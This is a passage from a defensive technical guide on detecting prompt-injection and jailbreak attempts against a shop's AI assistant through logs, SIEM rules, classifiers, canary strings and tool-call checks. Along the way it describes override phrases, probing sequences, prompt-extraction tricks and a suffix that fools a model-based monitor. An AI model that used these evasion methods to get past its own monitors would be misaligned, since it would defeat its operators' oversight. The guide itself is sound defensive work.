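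Meta's PromptGuard, a weaker detector, caught 22.8% of injections in the same tests at its default threshold of 0.5, with a false positive rate of 2.9%. Lowering that rate to about 1% required raising the threshold to 0.99988, which reduced recall to 12.8%.

A threshold that close to 1 suggests that the scores should not be read as probabilities. Shire and Kim trained one classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 even though the versions performed almost equally well. An organization that installs a new version of a classifier therefore has to set the threshold again. Adjusting the threshold also cannot correct errors with extreme scores. In one of the five versions, 32% of the harmless prompts about security and related subjects scored 0.9 or higher.

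Published figures also tend to overstate how well detectors work, because researchers often choose the threshold using the same data they report results on. Jacob and colleagues did so and wrote that they should have used separate data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) also does it and points out that a live system would have to fix the threshold in advance. One way to do that comes from a setting in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), which uses the score that flags 1% of an application's own normal tool outputs. The shop could score a few thousand ordinary reviews and take the score that only the top 1% exceed. It should set a separate threshold for chat messages in the same way, because they look quite different from reviews.

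Long documents need a stricter threshold than short ones. A detector that reads a limited stretch of text has to cut a document into windows, and many systems flag the whole document if any one window scores too high. If each window has a false positive rate of p, then a harmless document with N windows gets flagged with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless document is 9.6% for ten windows. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives a figure of 98% for a 2,000-word document that its detector cuts into 402 windows. These figures assume that errors are independent across windows. Errors in windows from the same page probably tend to occur together, so the real figure may be lower, but a threshold that works for a two-line review can still produce more false alarms than analysts can handle when the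 assistant retrieves a manual.

### The argument over phrase lists

David C of the NCSC advises designers to be "wary" of blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* restated this as a claim that such filters are "completely ineffective", which is stronger than anything in his post. His argument is about defence, where it is hard to dispute, because Shire and Kim's rules would have let more than 96% of the attacks through, and an attacker who sees that a message was blocked can rephrase it.

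The rules are still worth keeping as indicators, because a rule that catches some attacks with little effort is useful even if it misses most of them. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their confirmed injections, but they had found those injections by searching for listed phrases, so they could not count ones that were worded differently. Their result shows that people who use stock phrases copy from a small number of templates, but not how many attackers use stock phrases. Google's impression that attacks on the web are mostly unsophisticated has the same limit, since its scan also began with a list of phrases.

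Phrase rules have two practical advantages over a classifier. An analyst can read the phrase that triggered a match, whereas a score of 0.97 doesn't show why the text was flagged. When the team learns of a new trick, it can also search last month's logs for the wording within minutes, without retraining a model.

The shop should keep its phrase rules, but a match should raise suspicion of the session without blocking the message, so the sender doesn't learn which words to avoid. The absence of a match shouldn't lower suspicion. Fewer matches don't necessarily mean fewer attacks, because the attackers may have changed their wording.

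### Who wrote the text

The phrase "ignore previous instructions" in a customer's message is a reason to suspect that customer's account. The same phrase in a retrieved product review suggests an indirect injection, and the customer may be its victim. Microsoft (2025) lists possible harms of indirect injection, including theft of the user's data and unintended actions carried out with the user's credentials.

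Jacob and colleagues go further and treat chat messages as harmless by definition, because they consider users unlikely to attack themselves. That makes sense when someone talks to a model with no application in between, but not for the shop, where a customer who overrides the assistant's instructions might get a refund.

A detector should therefore check each piece of text before the application joins them, and the log should store each result with the source of the text. If the detector sees only the finished prompt, the alert will not show whether the phrase came from the customer or from a review. The shop's system prompt may also trigger an alert, since a line forbidding the assistant to reveal its instructions resembles the attacks that the rules are written to detect.

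Users may not have written everything in their messages, because people paste text from elsewhere. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025) gives three possible causes for an alert about hidden characters: a malicious user, an innocent user who pasted text containing them, or a connected knowledge source that added them. Invisible characters are particularly weak evidence of intent, because a customer who copies a seller's message into the chat cannot see them.

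Instructions in a retrieved page may not be an attack on the user either. Among the injections they found on ordinary web pages, Khodayari and colleagues attributed 81% to the site's own operator. Across all their sources, about 4,100 injections told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors. If the shop's assistant finds a notice on an outside seller's page forbidding AI training, the rule has correctly detected an instruction meant for a machine, but nobody is attacking the customer.

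When the text came from a review, the shop should examine the reviewer's account first. The earlier sample log record included the customer's pseudonym and the version of each retrieved document but not its author, so the shop should add an author ID for every review and seller description the assistant reads.

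## Repeated attempts and other patterns of use

A customer who asks the shop's assistant what it isn't allowed to do may just be curious. If the same customer then claims that a manager has lifted the 30-day limit, is refused, and asks for the refund again as part of a game, the messages together are much stronger evidence of a bypass attempt than any one of them. A phrase rule or classifier usually scores one piece of text at a time, so the SIEM has to find patterns like this by comparing records from several requests.

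| Pattern | What to count or compare | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated override attempts | Messages from one account that match override indicators | An approved test |
| Rising refusal rate | Refusals as a share of an account's requests | A new model version that refuses more often |
| Rewording after each block | Similar messages soon after a block or refusal | A customer trying to make the assistant understand |
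| Probing before an attempt | Questions about the assistant's rules, then an override | Curiosity |
| One template, many accounts | The same text, apart from names and order numbers | A complaint letter copied from a consumer website |
| Calls to denied models | Access errors for each calling identity | A developer's wrong setting |
| Calls without the guardrail | Model calls with no guardrail ID | A test of a new deployment |

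Honest customers often reword their requests, but they usually change the facts, for example by correcting the order number. Someone trying to get around the refund limit keeps the order number and changes the story. The shop can detect this by counting failed refund calls for the same order, without comparing the wording. Three failures for order 20817 in one session would justify an alert.

The order of events matters when detecting probing. Alshammari and Alsaleh give the example "Can you ignore system instructions?", which tests the model without asking for anything forbidden. A customer who asks about the rules after a refusal is behaving normally, but one who asks first and then tries an override is more suspicious. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, has a query language called ES|QL that suits counting, but its *ES|QL rules* recommends another language, EQL, for ordered events. An EQL rule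 could require that a single session contain a question about the assistant's limits, then an override phrase, then a failed refund call. According to Elastic's *Create a detection rule*, the SIEM would raise one alert for the whole sequence.

### Elastic's rule for repeated violations

Elastic also publishes ready-made rules for Amazon Bedrock logs. The query in Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) has six steps:

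1. Read the log of model calls.
2. Select the calls in which a guardrail detected a violation.
3. Discard every field except the user, the model and the AWS account.
4. Count the calls for each combination of user, model and account.
5. Keep the combinations with more than one violation.
6. Sort them by count, highest first.

Elastic runs this query every 10 minutes over the last 60 minutes, so two violations in an hour can be enough for an alert.

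The rule's full name ends in "Over a Session", but the query doesn't use a session ID. This helps catch a customer who opens a new chat after each block, because they still count as one user. However, the name can mislead an analyst into expecting both violations in one conversation. The query also groups by model, so it misses a user with one violation on each of two models, because neither count reaches two.

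The user field is a bigger problem for the shop. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic Advances LLM Security with Standardized Fields and Integrations* gives an AWS identity as its example of a user ID in these logs. All the shop's calls share one such identity, so unless the shop puts customer pseudonyms in that field, the rule will count all customers' violations together. If the guardrail flagged 48 requests a day, or two an hour on average, the rule would fire for much of the day.

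A user can also violate a policy without trying to bypass it. For example, Bedrock guardrails can filter profanity, so an angry customer who swears twice could trigger the rule. Elastic lists misunderstandings and overly strict policies as possible harmless causes, and tells analysts to check whether the user was testing a new model or policy.

### Six alerts for the same two messages

Overlapping runs can produce duplicate alerts. Suppose a customer's messages violate the guardrail at 14:02 and 14:05, and the rule runs every ten minutes. The six runs from 14:10 to 15:00 all count both violations. In an ES|QL rule, each row of the result becomes an alert, so these two messages can produce six alerts.

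Elastic's SIEM can recognise a repeated event by its identifier, but only if the query returns the event itself. A query that counts events returns totals instead, and a preview of Elastic's documentation warns that it may create duplicate alerts when two runs count the same events. An optional setting suppresses repeated alerts for the same user, but it requires a Platinum subscription or higher, according to an earlier version of *Create a detection rule*.

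Without the overlap, each run would cover only the ten minutes since the last one, and the rule would miss any pair of violations that fell on either side of a run. With a 60-minute look-back, the rule catches every pair up to 50 minutes apart, provided that the logs arrive promptly, and some pairs up to 60 minutes apart. A team without the suppression setting should therefore keep the overlap and merge the alerts elsewhere, for example in its ticketing system.

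Each alert contains only the user, the model, the account and the count. To read the messages, the analyst has to search the log for that user's violations in the previous hour.

### Rules for denied models, errors and missing guardrails

Three of Elastic's other Bedrock rules also count events for each user.

| Rule | What it counts | Grouping | Fires above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple violations | Guardrail violations | User, model and account | 1 |
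| Missing guardrail | Calls with no guardrail ID | User | 5 |
| Denied models | Access-denied errors | User, model and account | 3 |
| Validation errors | Calls rejected for invalid parameters | User, account and minute | 3 |

A customer in the shop's chat window cannot choose the model or turn off the guardrail, because the application sets both. The last three rules are therefore mainly useful for detecting developers' mistakes and people who have AWS credentials, including stolen ones.

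The missing-guardrail rule covers calls that the violations rule misses, because a call that doesn't go through a guardrail produces no violation to count. According to its description, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) detects multiple calls within one minute. However, the query works out the minute of each call but then counts by user alone, so six calls spread over the 60-minute look-back will trigger it. Elastic kept this grouping in a version from September 2025. A developer trying out a model by hand could easily make six calls in an hour. The difference hardly matters for the shop's live assistant, which would make about seven unprotected calls a minute if it lost its guardrail setting.

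Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User* (2024) groups errors by clock minute. Four errors trigger the rule if they fall within the same minute, but not if two come just before 14:03 and two just after.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* (2024) groups errors by model, which has a worse effect. A thief with stolen credentials might try each of 20 models once to find out which ones work. This would produce 20 errors, but the rule would not fire because it requires more than three for a single model. Removing the model from the grouping fixes this. The shop's assistant uses only one model, so the shop can also alert on a single call to any other model under the assistant's identity.

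Elastic also has a similarly named rule, *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request* (2024), which fires when one blocked request matches several policies, so it doesn't measure repetition.

### Counting refusals

People who test a model's limits tend to get repeated refusals. Elastic Security Labs published a sample query that finds users who received three or more in a day. It matches only refusals containing the words "I cannot provide any information about", so it misses "Sorry, I can't help with that" and any refusal in another language. The refusal flag in the shop's own log is a better basis for the count. The shop should also count guardrail blocks, because a message the guardrail stops never reaches the model and so cannot produce a refusal.

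A refusal rate takes account of how much someone uses the assistant, but it is unstable in short sessions. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses 2% of ordinary requests. If refusals are independent, the standard deviation of the rate in a session of five requests is

σ = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 5) ≈ 0.063

A threshold two standard deviations above the average is then about 14.5%. A single refusal in five requests is a rate of 20%, which exceeds the threshold, and nearly a tenth of harmless sessions would have at least one refusal. Requiring at least three refusals as well as a high rate would remove most of these false alerts.

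The normal rate also changes when the shop changes its model or system prompt. Alshammari and Alsaleh recommend comparing against the old baseline every month, and treat a lasting difference of more than 10% as a possible change in the model's behaviour. If refusals rise for all customers on the day of an update, the shop should check whether the update caused the rise before looking for attackers.

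### An experiment with repetition rules and anomaly detection

Alshammari and Alsaleh tested several of these signals together at King Saud University. They used Phi-3 Mini Instruct, a small language model, behind a gateway that sent its logs to Elastic's SIEM. The first layer was a keyword filter, and the second was a set of four rules applied over a rolling 60-second window.

| Rule | Condition |
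|---|---|
| Keyword burst | More than three override phrases in a session |
| Refusal deviation | A session's refusal rate more than two standard deviations from the baseline |
| Token spike | A token count more than 1.5 times the rolling median |
| Provenance anomaly | A high-risk source in more than two sessions |

The third layer was a one-class support vector machine, a method that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever differs from it. It needs no examples of attacks. Seven numbers described each request: its token count, the entropy of the answer (a measure of how unpredictable the text is), whether the model refused, the response time, keyword matches, an outside detector's score and a risk score. The researchers put all seven on a common scale and compared requests x and y with a kernel, here a function that equals 1 for identical requests and approaches 0 as they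 become more different. In its usual form, with the researchers' setting of 0.1, it is

k(x, y) = exp(−0.1 ‖x − y‖²)

Training then finds a boundary around N normal requests by minimising

½‖w‖² + (1/νN) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

Here w and ρ define the boundary, and ξᵢ measures how far request i lies outside it. The setting ν limits the share of training requests that may fall outside. The researchers trained on 1,200 harmless requests with ν set to 0.05. They then chose an alert threshold meant to keep the false positive rate on other harmless requests to 15% or less, but 15% is very high for ordinary traffic.

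The test set had 900 malicious prompts and 200 harmless ones.

| Layers in use | Attacks detected | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 486 of 900 | 0.54 | 6 of 200 |
| Keywords and rules | 567 of 900 | 0.63 | 14 of 200 |
| Keywords, rules and anomaly detector | 729 of 900 | 0.81 | 22 of 200 |

The rules added 81 detections. The refusal rule accounted for 41 of them, the keyword burst for 28, the token spike for seven and the provenance rule for five. The anomaly detector added 162 more. The rules and the detector each added eight false positives, so in this test the detector found twice as many additional attacks with the same number of false positives. In 74% of the detector's additional detections, a high-entropy answer coincided with a slow response.

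### Doubts about the results

The 41 detections don't show how well the refusal rule would separate real customers from real attackers. The rule needs sessions with several requests, but the test set consists of single prompts, and Alshammari and Alsaleh don't explain how they grouped the prompts into sessions. If a script sent the malicious prompts in batches under one session ID, the test setup itself would have caused refusals to accumulate in those sessions.

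The origin of the attacks is also unclear. Alshammari and Alsaleh write that the malicious prompts came from a public dataset, with 180 each of direct injection, indirect injection, token smuggling (disguising text to evade filters), context hijacking and role-based jailbreaks. But *CySecBench* (Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes that dataset as 12,662 prompts in ten categories of cyberattack, such as cloud, malware and network attacks, none of which matches the five types in the experiment. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), an independent review, also describes ten categories.

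The example prompts in Wahréus and colleagues' paper are plain questions about how to carry out a cyberattack. They contrast their dataset with others whose prompts already contain injection techniques. The Riyadh researchers may have rewritten the prompts to create their five types, but they describe only selecting them. If they used the prompts unchanged, the experiment mostly tested whether the system could recognise requests for help with hacking, rather than attempts to override an application's instructions.

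The harmless prompts came from Stanford Alpaca, a separate public collection of instructions, which makes the task easier because a detector can score well by learning to tell the two collections apart. With only 200 harmless prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the measured false positive rate of 11% runs from about 7% to 16%. The reported precision of 0.97 depends on attacks making up 82% of the test set, a mix that Alshammari and Alsaleh acknowledge doesn't resemble live traffic.

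The paper's most striking claim is that the full system reduced the "attack success rate" to 19%. This rate is defined as the share of malicious prompts that produced a harmful answer, judged from the answers themselves. But the rates for the three settings, 46%, 37% and 19%, exactly match the shares of the 900 attacks that the system missed (414, 333 and 171). A separate measurement would give the same numbers only if the model complied with every missed prompt and none of the detected ones. That is hard to believe, since models refuse some attacks without any help, and the refusal rule depends on those refusals. The anomaly detector also needs the response time and the entropy of the answer, so it can score a request only after the model has answered. The success rate is probably just one minus recall, and it should not count as evidence that the system prevented harm.

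Another model would have different refusal patterns and response times, so the thresholds may not carry over from Phi-3 Mini. Alshammari and Alsaleh also make this point, and they advise organisations to start by observing traffic without blocking it. The shop could try the same layers that way, but it shouldn't expect a recall of 0.81.

### Response time

Slow answers are easy to detect because even a basic server log records response times. Splunk's experimental rule *Ollama Suspicious Prompt Injection Jailbreak* uses this signal for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers. Splunk reasons that attackers write complex, layered prompts, which take the model longer to process.

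Response time is only weakly connected to attacks. Long answers take more time whatever their subject, and long inputs and busy servers add further delay. Refusals are often short, so a failed attack may finish sooner than an ordinary question. Splunk lists complex questions, long documents, batch jobs and overloaded hardware as known causes of false positives.

The rule's threshold makes it even less suited to finding a careful attacker. The rule selects requests that took more than 30 seconds and fires when one network address sends a server more than 170 of them in ten minutes. A person who waits for each answer can make at most 20 such requests in that time. Exceeding 170 would require about nine requests running at once, so the rule actually detects automated load, although it rates every match as critical.

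The Splunk rule also has errors. According to its description, it monitors /api/chat, but its search omits that address. The pattern that reads the response time accepts a single number followed by a unit, so it appears to skip times written like "1m30s", which are among the longest. Splunk's page shows the rule failing its tests, and the rule is off by default.

A sample query from Elastic Security Labs finds users who, more than three times in a day, waited over five seconds for an answer to begin. Elastic presents these delays as signs of overload or inefficiency, which is a more reasonable use of them. The shop already logs token counts, which directly measure the length of a request and its answer. If it uses response time at all, it should compare requests of similar length to the same model at the same time of day, and treat a slow answer as a minor detail in a session that is suspicious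 for other reasons.

### Attackers who don't repeat themselves

Someone who copies a working prompt from a forum may need only one request. None of Elastic's counting rules will fire on it, because even the most sensitive one requires two violations. An anomaly detector can flag a single request, but only if the request, its answer or its timing looks unusual. Strong evidence from one request, such as hidden instructions in a customer's message followed by a refund call, should therefore be enough to raise an alert.

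Patient attackers can also avoid the rules. Two violations more than an hour apart never appear in the same run of Elastic's query, and a 60-second window is too short for most human conversations. Alshammari and Alsaleh warn of attackers who make each request 10% longer than the last. If the rolling median comes from the same session, their token rule would catch such a series only after at least eight earlier requests in the same minute. The shop can add a slower rule that counts each account's flags over 30 days, with a higher threshold because a frequent customer will collect a few accidental flags in a month.

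Attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts may never have more than one violation on each. The shop then has to group requests by something the accounts share, such as a network address, a payment card or a delivery address. A shared address is weak evidence on its own, because everyone in an office or a university may have the same one. The shop can also link accounts by the wording of their messages. It can replace names, order numbers and dates with placeholders, convert each message to a standard form, and count how many accounts sent the same standardized message in a day. Common questions such as "Where is my order?" will always have the highest counts, so the shop should count only messages that also match another indicator.

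Rules that group by user also miss indirect injection, because a poisoned review can affect 50 customers who each appear in the log once. The provenance rule from the Riyadh experiment rightly groups by source instead, but it covers only sources already marked as high-risk and requires three sessions within a minute. The shop has about 1.4 new sessions a minute, and few of them will involve the same product. The shop should count flags for each review and each reviewer over several days, including reviews nobody has suspected before.

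## Signs that a bypass has succeeded

An attacker can keep rewording a prompt, but the goal stays the same. Someone who wants the shop's money needs a refund to go through, and someone who wants the system prompt needs its text to appear in an answer. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than plain override commands. Such attacks use a plausible story to persuade the target to help, and that story may contain no phrase that a rule can match. The answer, the tool calls and the order system's records can still show what the attacker got.

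### Signs in the answer

The most direct sign of prompt leaking is an answer that repeats part of the system prompt. The shop can search every answer for sentences from the prompt, except those that customers are allowed to know, such as the 30-day refund limit. Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak* recommends trying this kind of screening before rewriting the prompt to resist leaks, because the extra instructions can make the model worse at its main task. The search misses the leak if the user asks for a translation of the prompt, or for only the first few letters of each line.

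A random marker string, often called a canary, makes some leaks easier to recognise. The application puts the string in the system prompt and searches every answer for it. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) instead plants such strings in retrieved documents, to detect answers that copy them. A match is strong evidence of a leak because, according to the paper, a model answering normal questions almost never outputs a string that has nothing to do with the task.

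The absence of a marker string from a response is weak evidence that the system prompt didn't leak. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) collected 11,000 prompts that had made an assistant built on GPT-3.5 reveal its system prompt. The marker check in Vigil, an open-source detector, caught none of them, and the one in Rebuff, a similar tool, caught at most 1% of any type of attack. Moving Vigil's marker into the middle of the instructions didn't help. The model may omit the string from a leak for the same reason it omits it from ordinary answers.

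Gakh and Bahsi then added a line telling the model to keep the marker secret unless someone asked for its instructions. With this line, Rebuff's check caught between 41% and 94% of each type. But the model outputs the marker because someone asked for the prompt, so an analyst has to read the answer to find out whether the rest of the prompt leaked too.

Vigil creates a new marker for each conversation. If the shop logs each conversation's marker, and its system prompt later appears on a forum with the marker intact, the shop can trace the leak to one conversation. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, treats a marker found outside the organisation as an alert that starts incident response.

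Passwords and access keys should never appear in the shop assistant's answers. Many keys have a fixed format that a pattern can match. Datadog's *Triage and Investigate AI Guard Signals*, documentation for a commercial guardrail, lists separate labels for AWS keys and Claude API keys. A match may be a placeholder from a manual or a password the customer has just typed, so an analyst has to check whether the credential is real and where it came from.

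Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* describes a broader check, still in preview, for kinds of sensitive data that have not appeared in an application's answers before. In the shop's case, the check would flag a bank account number but miss another customer's home address, because the assistant routinely gives out addresses. It also produces no alerts for a while after an application is added.

Microsoft has different alerts for known phishing links depending on where the link came from. A link that first appears in a tool result or an answer suggests a poisoned source, whereas a user who pastes one may only be asking whether an email is genuine. A list of known links will miss a site that the attacker has just set up. A shop's AI assistant has little reason to link to anything except the shop and its delivery companies, so the shop can flag every other domain.

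If the model complies right after several refusals, the user may have found wording that works. OpenAI offers a jailbreak guardrail that checks up to the last ten turns for gradual escalation, which would cover a whole session at the shop. An honest customer who corrects an order number also gets an answer after several refusals, so the analyst has to read the last message to tell the two cases apart.

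### Signs in the tool calls

A tool call can move money or expose records, and the application's code can log what each call did. If a customer asks a shop's assistant whether a kettle is dishwasher-safe and the assistant calls the refund tool, something has gone wrong, even if the whole conversation looks harmless. Microsoft has an alert for tool calls that deviate from an application's expected behaviour, but the shop can write simpler rules because its assistant has few tools.

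The arguments of a tool call can matter more than the choice of tool. A lookup or refund should concern an order that belongs to the signed-in customer. A refund should go back to the card that paid for the order, so a new card or account is worth checking, although the original card may simply have expired. If the assistant can also send email or open web pages, an attacker has more ways to get data out, so any address it has not used for that customer before is also worth checking.

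David C recommends watching failed calls because they can expose an attacker who is still refining an attack. At the shop, an outsider has to learn the refund tool's limits by trial and error, so the errors may appear before any money is paid out. David C also expects a team to know what an attacker might want from its system and what normal use looks like.

Datadog's example threshold is more than five denials by its guardrail in ten minutes. The reasons for tool errors are more informative than their number. Twenty timeouts across many customers mean that the order system is down, but if one account looks up twenty consecutive order numbers and each lookup is rejected because the order belongs to someone else, the user is probably searching for other people's orders. If the twenty-first lookup succeeds, an analyst should review it immediately.

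### Comparing each call with the user's goal

Nobody can list every unrelated call in advance, so some developers have a second language model compare each call with what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes one such check. Before a tool runs, the checking model receives the proposed call and up to ten turns of the conversation. It identifies the user's goal and returns a score from 0 to 1 for its confidence that the call doesn't fit that goal. The sample configuration sets the threshold at 0.7.

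In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the assistant proposes a weather lookup and a transfer of 1,000 to an unknown recipient. The check flags the transfer. After a tool runs, the model examines the result in the same way and would flag a weather report that included bank transactions. OpenAI says that, by default, the application rejects a flagged call but lets the assistant continue. The log should include rejected calls because the conversation may look normal afterwards.

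The result contains the inferred goal and the call, so an analyst can compare the two. It leaves out the model's explanation by default, which reduced the median delay by 40% on average in OpenAI's tests. The shop could rerun only the flagged calls with explanations turned on. OpenAI reports a median of about 1.5 seconds per check for the default model. A kettle refund has two tool calls and therefore needs four checks, which take about six seconds if run one after another. If the shop only wants alerts, it can check the log later without making the customer wait.

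OpenAI's published results don't establish how many false alarms to expect. An earlier edition of *Prompt Injection Detection* reported a recall of 98.6% for the default model at a false positive rate of 1%, on 1,000 synthetic conversations. The current edition uses 1,486 attacks and only 97 harmless conversations, and reports a recall of zero for the same model at the same false positive rate. One false alarm in 97 is 1.03%, so the 1% limit allows none. A recall of zero therefore means that no attack scored higher than the highest-scoring harmless conversation. The reported precision of 99.86% at a recall of 95% corresponds to about two false alarms, a rate of 2%, but with so few harmless samples the true rate could be well under 1% or as high as 7%.

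*Passing the Test You Trained On* is closer to the shop's situation. It tested two small language models on simulated retail and airline customer service, giving each model the user's request and one tool output. The models flagged 4.4% and 5.4% of the harmless outputs. Because a task can involve several outputs, 9.0% and 9.6% of the harmless tasks had at least one flag. When the threshold was set for a false positive rate of 1%, the models caught 54% and 78% of the injections, which the test had placed in product names. Larger models may do better.

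Anthropic runs a comparable check on Claude Code, its programming assistant. Most calls, including file reads, skip the check because they can't change anything. The shop could likewise skip the check for product searches. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's figures, the full system wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Its first stage alone missed 6.6% but wrongly flagged 8.5%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the check may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or the model knows too little about the user's systems.

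Comparing the assistant's actions with the user's goal has a more basic limit at the shop, where the user may be the attacker. A customer who invents a refund policy does want a refund, so the refund call matches the goal. OpenAI's check is also designed to allow related actions that help with the goal. The comparison is better suited to detecting indirect injection, if the planted instruction takes the assistant away from the customer's request.

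Attackers can also keep most of a legitimate result and change one detail, such as the starting time in a workshop announcement. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such injections on seven models and found that they succeeded more often than injections with a fixed, unrelated target. For a Meta model trained to resist injection, the success rate within three tries rose from 3.2% to 36.7% when the goal was an incorrect answer. The paper tested only the models, not goal checks, but when a call differs from the right one in a single argument, there is also little for a goal check to detect.

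*Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives its checking model more context for each argument of a risky call, including which tool supplied the value and an excerpt from that tool's output. This would show, for example, that an order number came from a product review rather than the customer's message. However, the excerpts also expose the checking model to hostile text. Gakh and Bahsi demonstrated this danger on Rebuff's model-based check of user prompts. When they added a suffix that imitated the layout of the check's template, the model scored a harmless string instead of the attack. Replacing GPT-3.5 with the stronger GPT-4o did not prevent this.

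### Who connected, and from where

Account and network records rarely prove a bypass, but they can change who the suspect is. The shop's server makes all the assistant's model calls, normally from a few known addresses. If the provider's log shows the shop's key in use from anywhere else, somebody has probably stolen the key, and the shop should replace it. The shop won't find a customer session for those calls because they don't pass through the application. Microsoft has an alert for changes in address range, client or sign-in method, and notes that valid requests can trigger it, as would happen if the shop moved its server.

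An unfamiliar IP address alone may only mean that the customer is using their phone away from home. An unfamiliar address and browser, followed by a refund to a new card, suggest that a thief has taken over the customer's account. Microsoft also raises alerts for connections through Tor, a network that hides the user's address, but acknowledges that Tor has legitimate uses.

An unusual client can show that a script is sending the messages. The shop's chat runs in a browser, so a request labeled as coming from a programming tool didn't come from the ordinary chat window. But any program can label its requests as coming from a browser, so a browser label doesn't rule out a script.

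### A refund for another customer's order

Suppose a signed-in customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund as store credit, but gives the number of someone else's order, 31460. The assistant looks up the order, finds that it arrived six days ago and issues the credit.

| Field | Value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| User | u-83d1 | Who asked |
| Source address and client | same as last month | No sign of a stolen account |
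| Guardrail | no flag | Nothing suspicious in the wording |
| Refusal flag | no | The assistant complied |
| Tool calls | look up order 31460: delivered six days ago; refund order 31460: success | Money moved, within the 30-day limit |
| Order owner | u-2b70 | The order is not the customer's |
| Refund destination | store credit, u-83d1 | The customer got the money |

Phrase rules, classifiers and counts of refusals or failed calls all miss this request. A goal check would probably pass it too, since the customer asked for a refund and the assistant gave one. The bypass is visible in the last two fields, which are both missing from the sample log record described earlier. The refund tool should log the order's owner, using the same pseudonyms as the user field, so that the SIEM can raise an alert whenever the owner and the user differ.

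The alert doesn't prove theft, because the kettle may have been a gift or the customer may have mistyped a digit of the order number. A typo is likely if u-83d1 has a kettle order with a similar number. The analyst should check whether the order number appears in the customer's own message. If it appears only in a retrieved review, the reviewer is the more likely suspect.

An ordinary authorisation check would have stopped the refund. With this check, the tool's code takes the customer's identity from the signed-in session and searches for an order that has the requested number and belongs to that customer. If it finds none, it returns an error, regardless of what was written in the chat. Web developers use the same check to stop customers from opening other people's orders by editing the number in a page's address. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav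 Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. This rule leads to the same design.

The lookup tool needs the check as well, or it will still reveal the other customer's address. When either tool rejects a call, it should log that the order belongs to another account but tell the model only that it found no such order. Otherwise the assistant may pass the reason on to the customer, who will then learn which order numbers are real.

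## How many alerts will be false

Analysts have to read the alerts a detector raises, so the shop should work out how many to expect before turning it on. The number depends on the detector's recall, its false positive rate, and the base rate, which is the share of requests that are real attempts. The shop's base rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

### From test results to precision

Suppose a share b of all requests are bypass attempts, and a detector has recall r and false positive rate f. The attempts it flags make up a share br of all requests, and the harmless requests it flags make up (1 − b)f. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the precision:

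precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

The full system that Alshammari and Alsaleh tested had a recall of 0.81 and a false positive rate of 11%. At the shop, it would flag about 8 of the 10 real attempts each day and about 1,099 of the 9,990 harmless requests. Its precision would be 0.7%, compared with 97% in the researchers' attack-heavy test.

With the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the shop would get about 10 false alerts a day, and precision would be 45%. Better recall helps much less. If the Riyadh system caught every attempt but still flagged 11% of harmless requests, its precision would rise only from 0.7% to 0.9%.

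The formula is Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied to systems that detect break-ins from computer logs. He imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. A detector that flags every intrusion record and one in 100,000 harmless records has a precision of 66%. If its recall drops to 70%, precision is still 58%. But if it flags one in 1,000 harmless records, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect recall.

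The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Overall accuracy is misleading for the same reason, since a detector that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.9% of the shop's requests.

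Shire and Kim trained a classifier to detect prompt injection and calculated how its precision changes with the share of requests that are attacks. Its precision is 89% if one request in ten is an attack, but 7% if one in 1,000 is, as at the shop.

The lowest precision that analysts will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he used studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false, so even a precision of 45% is too low by that standard.

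### A forecast that is 300 times too low

Alshammari and Alsaleh also forecast false alerts for a service with 10,000 queries a day, the same volume as the shop's. A false positive rate of 0.110 would give 1,100 false alerts a day (10,000 × 0.110), but they write that it gives about 110 a month.

| | Published forecast | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per day | 3.7 | 1,100 |
| False alerts in 30 days | 110 | 33,000 |
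| Review time in 30 days, at 15 minutes each | 27.5 hours | 8,250 hours |

The corrected review time is 275 hours a day, which would keep 34 analysts busy for eight hours each. The published forecast would be right if the false positive rate were about 0.037%.

The paper's argument for deploying the system depends on this forecast. It compares 27.5 hours a month with the cost of one successful attack, which it puts at $500,000 to $2 million without citing a source. If an analyst costs $50 an hour, 8,250 hours cost more than $400,000 a month, far more than the shop loses by wrongly refunding a kettle.

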